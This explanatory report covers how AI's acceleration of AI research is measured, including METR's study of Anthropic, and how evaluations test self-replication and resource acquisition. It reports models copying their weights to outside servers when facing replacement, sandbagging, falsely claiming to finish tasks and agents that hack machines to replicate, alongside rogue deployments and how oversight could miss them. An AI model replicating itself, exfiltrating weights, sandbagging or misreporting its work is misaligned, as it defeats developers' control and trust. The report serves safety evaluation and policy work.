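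**Incident reporting** can combine evidence that companies see separately. A freelance platform might notice an account that is active around the clock, a bank might notice that the account's owner spends all their income on servers, and a cloud provider might notice that the same customer runs an unfamiliar model. Each fact has an innocent explanation, but together they give a reason to investigate, and the developer may be able to tell whether the model is a stolen copy of its own. The companies would need rules for sharing this information, since most of the accounts they flagged would belong to ordinary customers.

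**Coordinated shutdown** matters because the copies left at one provider can rebuild the population. Suppose ten providers each host a tenth of the 4,096 copies, and nine of them close every account on the same day. About 410 copies remain. If they can still find servers and double every 30 days, the population will return to its old size in about 100 days. Providers therefore have to act together and keep closing new accounts afterwards. For a model with public weights, they would have to keep doing this permanently.

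Most of these measures would not constrain a fast AI researcher running in its operator's data centre, because it needs no account and makes no payments. Likewise, requiring a person to approve each training run does not constrain a system that acquires resources but never trains a model. A company with only one set of safeguards therefore remains exposed to the other danger, except where a measure such as weight security addresses both.

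### Would such rules hold back useful research?

Slowing AI researchers would delay their discoveries. For example, a model that could help cure a disease couldn't be used until its safety assessment was finished. Identity checks would also inconvenience small companies whose agents have good reasons to rent servers. Limits on AI research could even delay work on alignment, because the same fast researchers could be doing it.

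Amodei accepts part of this objection. In remarks quoted in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, he rejects stopping or pausing AI development, partly because of its benefits and partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. He argues instead for slowing down enough to proceed safely.

Narrow rules can make these safeguards less disruptive. For instance, the 14-day wait applies to using a new model for research on future models, so it need not by itself delay a hospital that wants to study a disease with the model. An agent can keep its server if a company accepts responsibility for the account. Slower training also gives researchers time to finish their longest alignment tests.

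Exempting safety research is harder when the limits cover AI research as a whole. Training on human feedback made models better behaved and more useful, so a company could describe much of its ordinary development as safety work. An outside evaluator would have to judge which projects qualified, and some useful ones would probably have to wait.

How far a developer falls behind by slowing down depends on who else slows down. A law could bind every leading US developer and so remove the fear of losing to a domestic rival, but it would not bind Chinese developers. Amodei estimates that Chinese models are rarely more than six to 12 months behind. A six-week delay would use up only part of that lead, but a year-long slowdown could use up all of it unless China agreed to similar limits.

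## How is AI's acceleration of research measured, and what has been found?

Anthropic's threshold for automated research depends on how much faster its models are improving and how much of that speedup AI causes. *Research acceleration* is how many times faster AI progress is than in a stated earlier period, whatever the reason. Finding the part caused by AI requires an estimate of how fast the company would have progressed without AI's help.

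Evaluators use four kinds of evidence: tests on research tasks, surveys of staff, the share of the work that AI does, and how quickly models' measured abilities rise. Each can mislead, often because it measures something easier to count than research progress.

### Tests on research tasks

A task test gives a model technical work and scores the result. CORE-Bench, for instance, checks whether an agent can reproduce the results of published research. Outlook Business' *Anthropic Says AI Can Build Itself, Asks Rivals to Slow Down* reports that models succeeded 20% of the time in 2024 and saturated the benchmark 15 months later. When a benchmark is saturated, the best models all score near the maximum, so their scores no longer show which is better or by how much. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, most of Anthropic's autonomy tests were saturated by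 February 2026, and the company's case that Claude Opus 4.6 posed little risk relied on a survey of 16 staff instead.

METR's time horizon has no fixed ceiling as long as evaluators can keep adding longer tasks, but the result depends heavily on the success rate they choose. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that the model's horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes at a 50% success rate and only 27 minutes at 80%. The estimate was also imprecise, with an upper limit of over 20 hours, which METR attributed to having too few long tasks.

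Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a 50% success rate doesn't show whether an AI is reliable, and that the tasks cover only software. Reliability strongly affects research speed. Suppose a job takes a person eight hours, and checking an AI's attempt takes two. If half the attempts fail and the person has to redo those jobs from scratch, the average job takes six hours of human time, so the AI makes the person only 1.3 times faster. If 95% of the attempts succeed, the average falls to 2.4 hours and the person becomes 3.3 times faster. Marcus also thinks much of the recent improvement came from tools such as code interpreters, and less from the underlying models. That is a fair point about how models improve, but a company can also use those tools to speed up its research.

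Most tests also start from a clear problem with a known way to score the answer. Kirgis and colleagues tried something closer to real research in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A repeat of one case with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome. Two cases are too few to establish a general success rate, and authors who have already answered a question may be hard to please. Still, the agents failed to produce findings that experts in the subject accepted, an ability that coding benchmarks don't measure.

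### What staff say about their own productivity

Surveys can cover the messy parts of research that tests leave out, because staff know how they spend their time. Staff are worse at estimating how long the same work would have taken without AI. In a trial METR published in 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer on their own open-source projects when they could use AI tools, but afterwards believed the tools had made them about 20% faster.

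This result makes later surveys hard to trust. In one Anthropic system card, a technical report on a new model, heavy users reported a median productivity gain of twofold and a mean of more than threefold. In *wunan's shortform*, wunan cited METR's trial as a reason not to believe these figures. The tools have improved since that trial, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) found signs that newer models do speed developers up. But METR could no longer rely on its trial to measure the speedup, because the trial required programmers to do some of their work without AI, and many had become unwilling to.

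By October 2026, self-reported productivity gains had grown much larger. The Indian Express reports that in informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff who used the company's most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. That was double the gain they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considered these polls very weak evidence because people had put little effort into their answers and because one employee's gain is not the same as a speedup of the whole company.

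Researchers can overstate how much more productive AI makes them even when they answer honestly. A researcher who used to test one idea a week and now tests twelve may say that she is twelve times as productive. But if she used to test her best idea each week, the other eleven are probably worse, and she might have learned most of what mattered from testing the best one.

### How much of the work AI does

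Companies can also record how much of the work AI does. According to Outlook Business, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, and one employee had not written any code for five months. But AI could write all of the code while staff still specified each change and directed all of the research.

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, published in September 2026, estimates how much of the company's AI research Claude leads, with people supervising. The estimated share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so an error in how Claude judges its own contribution would affect all the estimates.

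Even if the 26% figure is accurate, the gain it represents could vary widely. Suppose staff used to complete 100 pieces of research a month. If Claude takes over 26 of them and those no longer need any human time, the same staff could get through the work about 1.35 times as fast. But if staff still do all 100 and Claude leads another 35 that nobody would previously have thought worth doing, its share is also 26% (35 out of 135). In that case, staff save no time, and the company gains only the value of the extra 35.

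*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and plausibly automates nearly all of it by the end of that year. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement.) The forecast assumes that the remaining work is no harder to automate than the first quarter of the work was. Companies tend to automate the easiest work first, so the last few per cent could take much longer.

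OpenAI uses a different milestone, an "automated research intern", which is a system that works under human direction on well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had reached this milestone by its own measurements. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention. OpenAI therefore counts a task as a success even if a person had to step in, which is reasonable for an intern but leaves unclear how much staff time each success required. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI next aims to have an AI researcher that can advance deep learning and alignment by March 2028.

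### Why more output need not double progress

Large gains in output lead to smaller gains in the speed of AI progress. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that when AI made engineering 1.6 times as fast, overall AI progress became about 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. Engineering is only part of the labour in AI research, and labour is only one input to better algorithms, since experiments also need computing power. Better algorithms account for perhaps 60% to 80% of AI progress, and the rest comes from larger training runs and more spending on data.

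The last step alone makes a considerable difference. If algorithms provide 70% of progress and everything else continues as before, algorithms have to improve about 2.4 times as fast to double the overall rate of progress.

The same reasoning shows that a twelvefold gain in productivity could be compatible with a doubling of progress. In the Cobb–Douglas model described earlier, where researchers have a one-third share, 12 times as much labour produces only 12^(1/3), or about 2.3, times as much research effort. If algorithms improve in proportion to that effort and provide 70% of progress, the total is

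0.3 + 0.7 × 2.3 ≈ 1.9

or about 1.9 times the old rate. All three inputs are rough, so the result does not confirm the survey. But the staff and the company's benchmark scores could both be right.

Even so, METR argued in a short note that the eightfold rise in merged code makes it plausible that Anthropic's researchers are more than twice as productive.

### How fast the models themselves improve

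The rate of capability gain comes closest to what the thresholds are about. An evaluator plots the scores of successive models against time and compares the slope in two periods. Anthropic uses the AECI, its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which also includes benchmarks that are not public. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos #3*, explains that the index uses *item response theory*, a method from educational testing. In a standard form, the expected score p of a model on a benchmark is

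p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. Statisticians estimate all of these together from a table of scores. A model with C equal to D is expected to score 50%. Since every model and benchmark ends up on one scale, a model from 2024 can be compared with one from 2026 even if they share only a few tests.

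The index has no natural unit, so saying that progress has doubled assumes that ten points near the top represent as much progress as ten points further down. No statistical method can guarantee that. The benchmarks also consist of tasks that are easy to grade.

Models could improve faster because of AI assistance, more hardware, more staff or one very good idea. The slope alone is not enough to tell these causes apart, so an evaluator needs evidence from inside the company.

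### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR gathered evidence for its study between 12 August and 29 October 2026 and published the study on 5 November. The study drew on data about each stage of training and the computing power it used, benchmark scores for unreleased models, the company's own analyses of how much AI speeds up its work, forecasts for a future model, and interviews with staff. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it free access to their models.

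METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. According to METR's own summary, most of its staff on the project held this view, though they still disagreed among themselves (reproduced in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*).

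The benchmark estimate was slightly lower, with Anthropic's AECI scores rising since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). An analyst can exaggerate a change by choosing its start date after seeing the data, or by including a model that makes it look larger. Rodriguez says in an 80,000 Hours podcast episode on the study that METR repeated the analysis with other statistical methods, with other sets of benchmarks, and without certain models. Almost every version still showed progress at around twice the old rate.

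The three unreleased models mentioned earlier raise METR's estimate of the acceleration, and released products alone would have shown a slower trend. Infobae reports that the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave an acceleration of 1.7, and that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models.

METR listed several reasons why its estimate might be too high. The index favours tasks that a program can check. Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, so a return to normal would look like acceleration. METR may also have given too little weight to causes other than AI. But the estimate might instead be too low, because some growth rates seemed to have risen again very recently and the index has sometimes understated how much more useful a model had become. Rodriguez gives the example of mathematics, where test scores have not started rising much faster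 even though models have begun to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

The finding surprised several people who follow the subject closely, including members of METR. Ryan Greenblatt, who studies AI risk, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026 and said he had been seriously wrong. Mowshowitz replies that the companies' own statements were already evidence of this, since Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 six weeks earlier.

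### How much of the speed-up came from AI?

METR's best guess is that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration in October 2026. It considers this figure very uncertain and says other causes probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025.

If the 80% refers to the extra progress, AI adds 0.8 times the old rate of progress and other causes add 0.2 times. Without AI, the company would therefore have progressed at 1.2 times its old rate. At twice the old rate, progress is about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI (2 divided by 1.2), so attributing the whole doubling to AI slightly overstates its effect.

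METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the speed-up. A hiring spree, a new source of data or a research breakthrough could have started it, but METR thinks none of them explains why it has lasted. The timing is also consistent with AI being the cause, because the steeper slope begins around the time Claude became able to write code by itself for hours. Researchers told METR that AI had greatly sped up their own areas. One described finding promising directions because people can "spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks", an example of easy experiments replacing careful choice.

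In April 2026, Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify in Claude Mythos Preview to human research. In interviews, the people involved had told the company that the AI models available at the time did not help significantly. This agrees with METR's view that AI became the main cause only later. The first months of the steeper trend are therefore poor evidence for a feedback loop, even though they contribute to the figure of 1.9.

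CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* notes that METR did not find AI systems running the research. METR did see signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. It found no shortage of computing power, data or algorithmic ideas that seemed likely to stop further progress within 12 months. However, its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it got more information, and it isn't confident in this conclusion.

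The redactions mentioned earlier cover most of the reasoning behind the 80%, and METR admits that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal. It published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, so readers can at least see where the gaps are. METR also says that researchers at both organisations are unsure how the evidence fits together, so even the full text might not settle the matter.

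### Was part of the speed-up a single jump?

The philosopher Toby Ord interprets the benchmark scores differently. As Rodriguez explains, Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier Claude models, and a larger run usually brings a one-time gain in ability. After allowing for that gain, Ord finds that progress is only about 1.4 times as fast as before.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the index used to rise by 10 points a year and then rose by 19 in the year after October 2025. If 5 of those points came from a single increase in model size, the underlying pace is 14 points a year, or 1.4 times the old one. Whether to subtract the 5 points depends on what the estimate is for. They reflect a real gain in capability, but a forecaster who expects another 19 points the following year is assuming that the company can make a similar jump in size again.

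Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies that METR based its conclusion mainly on evidence that Anthropic redacted, and that the test scores are only the part of the analysis left unredacted. METR says the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. This is a sensible answer to the objection that METR overlooked Ord's point, but nobody outside METR and Anthropic can check it.

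The unreleased models are better evidence against a one-time gain, because they come after the jump. If the gain were one-time, the trend would jump at Mythos and then return to its old slope. Mowshowitz considered that a valid reading of the public models alone, but thinks the newer internal models rule it out. The evidence would be stronger if outsiders knew how large those models were, since a series of ever larger models could also keep the trend steep. The economist Karthik Tadepalli tested METR's result against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but said he ended up convinced.

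When Mythos appeared, Ramez Naam argued that Anthropic had accelerated but the field as a whole had not, because Claude models had previously scored well below OpenAI's and had now moved narrowly ahead. METR accepts that the speed-up looks smaller when measured against other companies' models. It suggests that Anthropic may have been catching up, or that its rivals may have tuned their models more closely to the tests. Catching up is usually easier than leading, because others have already shown what works, so if Anthropic was catching up, the pace is less likely to last.

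| Estimate | Times the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| System card for Claude Opus 5.5 | at least 1.5 |
| System card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 |
| METR, benchmark scores | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, all evidence | about 2 (1.3 to 3 plausible) |
| Ord, benchmark scores without the jump | about 1.4 |

Ord and METR differ on how close Anthropic is to doubling its pace of progress, and therefore on whether Anthropic's policy should already apply. They do not disagree about whether progress has sped up, since Ord's figure lies within METR's plausible range.

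### Weak and strong recursion

Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI but wrote in a personal capacity in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, accepts that AI is speeding up AI research but questions how alarming this is. In what he calls *weak recursion*, a technology is an important input into better versions of itself, as when smiths used iron tools to make more and better iron, or railways carried the materials for new railways. In *strong recursion*, a technology can plan and carry out the development of its successor by itself, which as far as anyone knows has never happened. Ball sees ample evidence of weak recursion in METR's study and almost none of strong recursion.

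Ball bases part of his argument on METR's phrase "well-specified tasks". He asks who specifies these tasks, and suspects that people usually do. But the phrase describes the tasks on which Anthropic's models are getting better, not how the company divides up its research. The study's finding that research goes faster mainly through AI assistance supports his conclusion better.

Ball also points out that METR ruled out only training computation, which is not the only kind. Anthropic's agents write code, design experiments and generate data on *inference* hardware, the processors that run finished models, and every leading company has added a great deal of it since early 2024. David Holtz of OpenAI and Séb Krier of Google DeepMind were also sceptical. The first two objections to circulate were a lack of rigour, largely because of the redactions, and the suggestion that spending on computing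 power was growing even faster than Anthropic's capabilities. If a company has to buy much more hardware for each increase in pace, its budget limits the acceleration. This is consistent with METR's 80%, because running more AI researchers on more processors is one of the ways AI speeds up research, but it makes a self-sustaining loop on fixed hardware look further off.

The reply to Ball is that weak recursion can be dangerous too. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, progress can accelerate by itself while people still do part of the research. Ball agrees that weak recursion could bring faster gains over the next year than anyone has seen. He supports outside evaluators, incident disclosure and safety audits for the largest companies, but opposes banning the use of AI to improve AI, partly because companies also rely on it for monitoring, security and alignment research.

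Ball's distinction matters for choosing safeguards. If people still direct the research, they can slow it down. They would lose much of that ability under strong recursion, and Ball thinks handing over control in this way should be illegal.

### What METR made of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic publishes its own assessments of these risks, and METR has reviewed the sections on automated research in two of them. METR published the first review on 8 May 2026 and the second on 5 November, the same day as its study of acceleration.

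The February report argued that catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. METR agreed with that conclusion but not with the argument for it. The staff survey was small, its questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". On the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. Later evidence persuaded it, including its own tests of the model and the absence of any public report that the model had automated an important field. METR also objected that Anthropic had considered full automation but not the possibility of a large acceleration before that point. Six months later, METR found such an acceleration at Anthropic.

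In August, Anthropic changed its account and said that AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR compared the public report with a private version and other internal data, and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted by KSL. According to Rodriguez, Anthropic had written that progress had sped up "by less than a factor of 2", but METR got 1.97 from the company's private numbers. That figure fits the public wording, but a reader of the public report could not have told it from 1.2, and so could not have known whether the company was months away from its threshold or practically there.

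According to the two reviews, Anthropic reached the right conclusion in February but had weak evidence for it. By August it had much better evidence, but its public wording made the situation sound less urgent than that evidence suggested.

### What Anthropic told investors

Accounts of whether Anthropic has met its threshold differ because the company changed its statement within a few weeks. It was preparing to sell shares to the public and amended its S-1, the registration statement required in the United States, more than once.

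Anthropic's original S-1, from October 2026, described faster AI research mainly as a business plan. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, summarises the plan as "closing the loop" and reports that Anthropic expected to lose to its rivals if it failed.

Anthropic filed an amended version on 2 November, according to *Anthropic avertizează asupra riscului de a pierde controlul asupra inteligenței artificiale*, a Romanian news report that relays TechCrunch's reporting. Hyperdimensional quotes the amended version's warning that Anthropic "may imminently meet" its policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. The warning concerned future models. UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold* adds that Anthropic had not found any current model over the threshold and was still evaluating the data.

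In its earlier filing, Anthropic said it might imminently meet the threshold. Rodriguez reports that in a later filing, made after METR's study appeared, Anthropic told investors it had now met the threshold, based on both its current pace and what it expected from its next models. Anthropic said it was evaluating the implications but did not announce what it would do. Zinner's account agrees.

Anthropic's reliance on expected progress matters because METR's central figures may fall just short of the policy's threshold. If the pace of progress doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, the new pace would be twice the fastest earlier pace, which satisfies one of the policy's comparisons, but only about 1.7 times the pace expected without AI. With AI still causing 80% of the increase, progress would have to be nearly 2.7 times as fast as before to satisfy both comparisons. Ajeya Cotra of METR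 still thought, after reading the study and the policy, that the threshold had "already been crossed". METR's interviews and surveys give her view some support, because they suggested that the use of AI was doubling the pace of progress. The inputs are so uncertain that Anthropic could have defended either answer for the present, but its forecast for the next models made the decision easier.

In securities filings, companies have legal reasons to warn investors about every serious risk, and an AI developer may also benefit if investors believe that its products are improving themselves. When Anthropic suggested a slowdown in June, Gary Marcus accused it of doing so to help its expected share sale. But Anthropic also acknowledged in its filings, against its own interest, that it had failed to identify significant accelerations in its development before they happened, and that it might fail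 again. It does not expect to be able to safely use Claude to develop new models fully autonomously, without substantial human oversight, and is considering a policy change to keep people in control.

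## How is the ability to acquire resources tested, and what has been found?

Evaluators test resource acquisition with invented tasks that resemble the steps a self-supporting AI system would take, usually on isolated machines with imitation banks and cloud providers. They have no records of real cases to study, because nobody has documented an AI system that supported itself for long. METR, by contrast, could study research acceleration in Anthropic's own records because the research was already under way. Evaluators of resource acquisition also have to judge how a model that passes their tests would perform in the real world.

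### From twelve tasks to RepliBench

In 2023, ARC Evals, the team that later became METR, connected GPT-4 and Claude to tools that let them act on a computer, and gave the four resulting agents twelve tasks. An easy task was finding information in a set of files, and a harder one was carrying out an entire phishing attack, which involves tricking someone into giving away a password. The agents finished only the easiest tasks. That was reassuring, but a mixed list of twelve tasks can't show which ability an agent lacks or how close it is to having them all.

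RepliBench, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), comes closer to answering those questions because it separately tests each of the four parts of replication described earlier. AISI's researchers identified the parts by working backwards from a system that replicates across the internet, much as engineers use fault trees to trace the causes of accidents. AISI's summary of the results, *RepliBench*, describes 20 families of tasks.

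| Part | Example of a task |
|---|---|
| Obtaining money and computing power | Open an account with a simulated cloud provider, or pass a simulated identity check |
| Obtaining weights | Copy a model's weights to another server despite security measures of varying strength |
| Replicating onto new computers | Start a working copy that can start a further copy |
| Persisting | Build a system that coordinates a network of machines, following a written specification |

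AISI scored the models by *pass@10*, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds. The best of the seven models it tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% in 15 of the 20 families, but on the hardest variants it did so in only nine. Pass@10 is a generous measure, because a model that succeeds in 7% of its attempts at a task has about an even chance of succeeding at least once in ten. It suits threats that can keep trying, but it is a poor guide to whether a system can complete steps that it has to get right the first time.

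The models did best on tasks with a clear interface, such as choosing a suitable server on a cloud provider's website or sending a cryptocurrency payment. They had some success persuading simulated people to give them money. All of them failed the identity check, and they struggled to get past realistic protections on model weights and to set up copies that would keep running. AISI expected models to do better on the identity check soon, because image generators had improved since the test.

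### The rise from 5% to 60%

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* tracks 11 of the 20 RepliBench evaluations over time. In early 2023, the best model succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. These figures are average success rates over ten attempts at each task. They aren't directly comparable with Claude 3.7 Sonnet's pass@10 results, because a given percentage is harder to reach as an average than on pass@10.

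The five top-scoring models in the third quarter of 2025 were best at the early stages, obtaining money and computing power, but still struggled to start copies on new machines and keep access to them. Such a model could rent a server but might not be able to install itself there. AISI considered models unlikely to replicate successfully in real-world conditions, partly because they would also have to remain undetected throughout.

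The data for this trend end in 2025, and AISI did not name the models they cover. Most evidence about the more capable models of 2026 comes from experiments that test several steps in one run.

### Why mastering the parts is not enough

Failures compound over a sequence of steps, as in the earlier ten-step example. If a model succeeds at each of five independent steps 80% of the time, it completes all five just 33% of the time. To complete all five 80% of the time, it would need to succeed at each step almost 96% of the time.

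A model can average 80% across five steps and still never complete the sequence, if it always fails the same step. In RepliBench, the identity check prevented models from completing any route that required a conventional bank account.

With five steps at 80% each, the result also depends heavily on whether the model can try again after a failure.

| After a failed attempt at a step | Chance of completing all five steps |
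|---|---|
| The run ends | 33% |
| Half the time the run ends, otherwise the model can try again | 55% |
| The model can try each step up to three times without penalty | 96% |

Evaluators can't tell which row applies from a benchmark that measures each step separately, because that depends on how closely banks, providers and security staff are watching. AISI therefore concludes only that a model probably can't replicate by itself if it can't do all the component tasks. A model that can do all of them may still fail to replicate.

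A mistake in one step may also cause a later step to fail. For example, a model might set up a server incorrectly and have no trouble until it tries to start a copy of itself there hours later. A test that provides a correctly configured server for the copying task would miss this problem. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* concluded that AI systems could not yet combine the relevant abilities in sequence, over long periods and in real environments.

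### Tests of the whole sequence

Palisade Research, a security research group, tested more of the sequence at once. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, an agent had to break into another computer, copy a model's weights and supporting software onto it, and start a working copy. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* reports that the success rate of leading models rose from 6% to 81% in a year. In one run, an agent based on Qwen 3.6, a model with public weights, moved through computers in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. Successful moves took about 50 minutes on average.

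The 81% result came from Claude Opus 4.6. Palisade had it install a Qwen model on the target computer rather than copy itself, because Anthropic does not publish Opus's weights. The result shows that Opus could break in and set up a model there. How far the copies could spread after that would depend on Qwen's abilities.

Breaking into the target seems to have been the main obstacle to replication for earlier models. Palisade's paper cites an experiment in which an older Qwen model replicated in 70% of attempts when researchers gave it direct access to the target. Palisade also found that replication success correlated closely with models' general hacking and coding skills, so tracking those skills may give evaluators early warning of improvements in replication.

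Palisade tested the agents on deliberately vulnerable computers, and its researchers stressed that real networks often have stronger protections, according to Euronews' *AI models can hack computers and self replicate onto new machines* (2026). The researchers also told the agents which machines to attack, whereas an agent on the internet would have to find vulnerable computers with enough processing power. In a simulator Palisade built, Opus produces 13,000 copies within 12 hours. The simulator assumes an unlimited supply of targets as weak as those in the test, and Palisade calls the result an upper limit.

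Jamieson O'Reilly, a security specialist who was not involved, compared the test environments to "soft jelly" in remarks quoted by Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*. He doubted that the agents would do as well against a company with even moderate monitoring. He also pointed out that copying 100 gigabytes through a company's network for every new victim would be very noticeable.

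This objection is weaker for small models. At one byte per parameter, a model with 9 billion parameters takes up about 9 gigabytes, less than a tenth of O'Reilly's figure. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) describes experiments at Anthropic with cheap internet-connected devices, such as television boxes and smart ovens. A model of that size got a language model running on eight of the nine types of hardware tested.

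Models with up to 30 billion parameters could complete many of the steps in Zhou and Freeman's tests, but made mistakes when they had to combine them. The larger GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole sequence in a simplified setting. If small models kept improving at their historical rate, they would do the same by the end of 2026. Zhou and Freeman think small models that can spread this way could follow soon after.

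A population on such devices would avoid the economic limits on a copy that rents processors, because the devices' owners would pay for the electricity. Nobody could shut it down from one central point. Its numbers might double every few days, compared with every 30 days for the self-funding copies in the earlier example. But a small model on a television box would be much less capable than a leading model in a data centre, so even a large population might have little ability to earn money or do research. The forecast also assumes that success in a simplified test will carry over to devices in people's homes.

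### Can an AI system run a business?

An agent that rents computers legally, instead of breaking into them, needs to earn money from customers. Vending-Bench, a simulation that the company Andon Labs published in 2025, tests whether an agent can run a small business over a long period. The agent starts with $500, pays a daily fee for a vending machine, orders stock and sets prices. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with about $2,200 on average, but its worst run lost money. The one person who tried the simulation finished with $844. Every model had runs in which it misread a delivery schedule, forgot an order or got stuck on something irrelevant, and never recovered.

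Newer models have done much better. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into about $8,000 in a second version of the test, which simulates a full year. Its profit was roughly $20 a day, while the rented server in the earlier example costs $384 a day. The result shows that the model can keep a simple business going for much longer than its predecessors could, but not how much it could earn as a programmer, because a vending machine's earnings are limited.

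Running a real shop was harder. In the spring of 2025, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run one in its San Francisco office for about a month, while people from Andon Labs restocked the shelves. Claude found suppliers and took requests from customers, but it also gave too many discounts, sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them, and for a time told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. The business started with about $1,000 and ended with less than $800. In a later phase with newer models and better tools, the shop mostly made money, although people could still talk the models into bad deals.

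The office trial left out several problems that an independent system would face. Anthropic provided the premises, the starting money and a legal business, so Claude never had to prove its identity to a bank. But Anthropic's staff were unusual customers who enjoyed trying to trick Claude. A copy of Claude selling ordinary programming work might face fewer tricks but far more competition.

Some companies now let agents handle money directly. AISI examined more than 1,000 public interfaces that connect AI systems to financial tools. Between December 2024 and July 2025, a growing share of new interfaces let agents read financial data and also carry out transactions, such as transferring assets. These agents work with their operators' permission, but an agent that already has access to a payment account can skip some of the steps that RepliBench tests.

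### How a test can mislead

Simulated services can make a model look more capable than it is. RepliBench's simulated cloud provider asks new customers to confirm an email address and a telephone number. A real provider may accept the same customer but close the account a few days later, after its fraud software flags how the account is used. A model that always passes the sign-up test could therefore still be unable to keep a server for a week.

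Tests can also make a model look less capable than it is. Some models in RepliBench claimed to have finished tasks they had not started, ended their runs early, or left out parts that seemed ethically dubious. Others noticed they were in a simulation and refused to continue. A low score in these cases partly reflects unwillingness, which further training or different instructions might remove.

AISI also acknowledges that it may underestimate what models can do, because it doesn't always give them as much computing power or as carefully designed tools as it could. When it spent two weeks improving one model's tools and instructions for a set of hacking tasks, the model's score rose by nearly 10 percentage points. A criminal or a company with a strong reason to make an agent succeed might spend much longer on this.

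A model that recognises a test may behave better or worse than usual. It might refuse a task it would carry out in ordinary use, or do something reckless because it assumes nothing in the test is real. An evaluator who sees only the model's actions may not be able to tell which has happened.

### Would a system try?

Agents in both RepliBench and Palisade's experiment are told what to do, so the tests measure what agents can do, but not what they would do without instructions. Palisade's paper cites research from 2024 in which leading models sometimes tried to copy their weights to an outside server after learning that they would be replaced. Those situations were artificial, and by late 2025 AISI had found no evidence of models spontaneously trying to replicate.

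*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) tests whether an agent makes copies of itself when its task gives it a reason to but nobody has told it to. The agent has to keep an AI service running while an automated process periodically shrinks the service to reclaim resources. An agent that copies itself in this test may just be doing its job well. It would be more worrying if the agent did so after someone had told it to stay within a fixed limit.

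Researchers can also study propensity by searching records of past tests, but this can easily miss rare behaviour. AISI used an automated monitor to check more than 2,700 transcripts for signs of *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately does worse than it could. AISI found no model that wrote about intending to underperform, though in a few cases models noticed that they were being tested and acted differently. Even if the monitor had caught every case, the result would not rule out very rare sandbagging. A model that sandbagged once in 10,000 runs on average would have about a 76% chance of showing no examples in 2,700 runs, but it would sandbag about a hundred times in a million.

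### METR's Frontier Risk Report

METR studied capability, propensity and opportunity together in its Frontier Risk Report, published on 19 May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how the companies used them. METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside these companies could start a *rogue deployment*, a group of agents that runs autonomously without people's knowledge or permission.

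According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents in February and March plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small rogue deployment. But they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one going if the company had seriously tried to shut it down. METR expected more robust deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

The obstacles to this differ from those in RepliBench. An agent that takes over some of its developer's processors needs no income or bank account, but it must avoid the developer's notice. METR found that agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, if progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and predicting how an opponent would react. A hidden deployment needs these abilities most, so agents could score well on engineering tasks long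 before they could hide from a developer.

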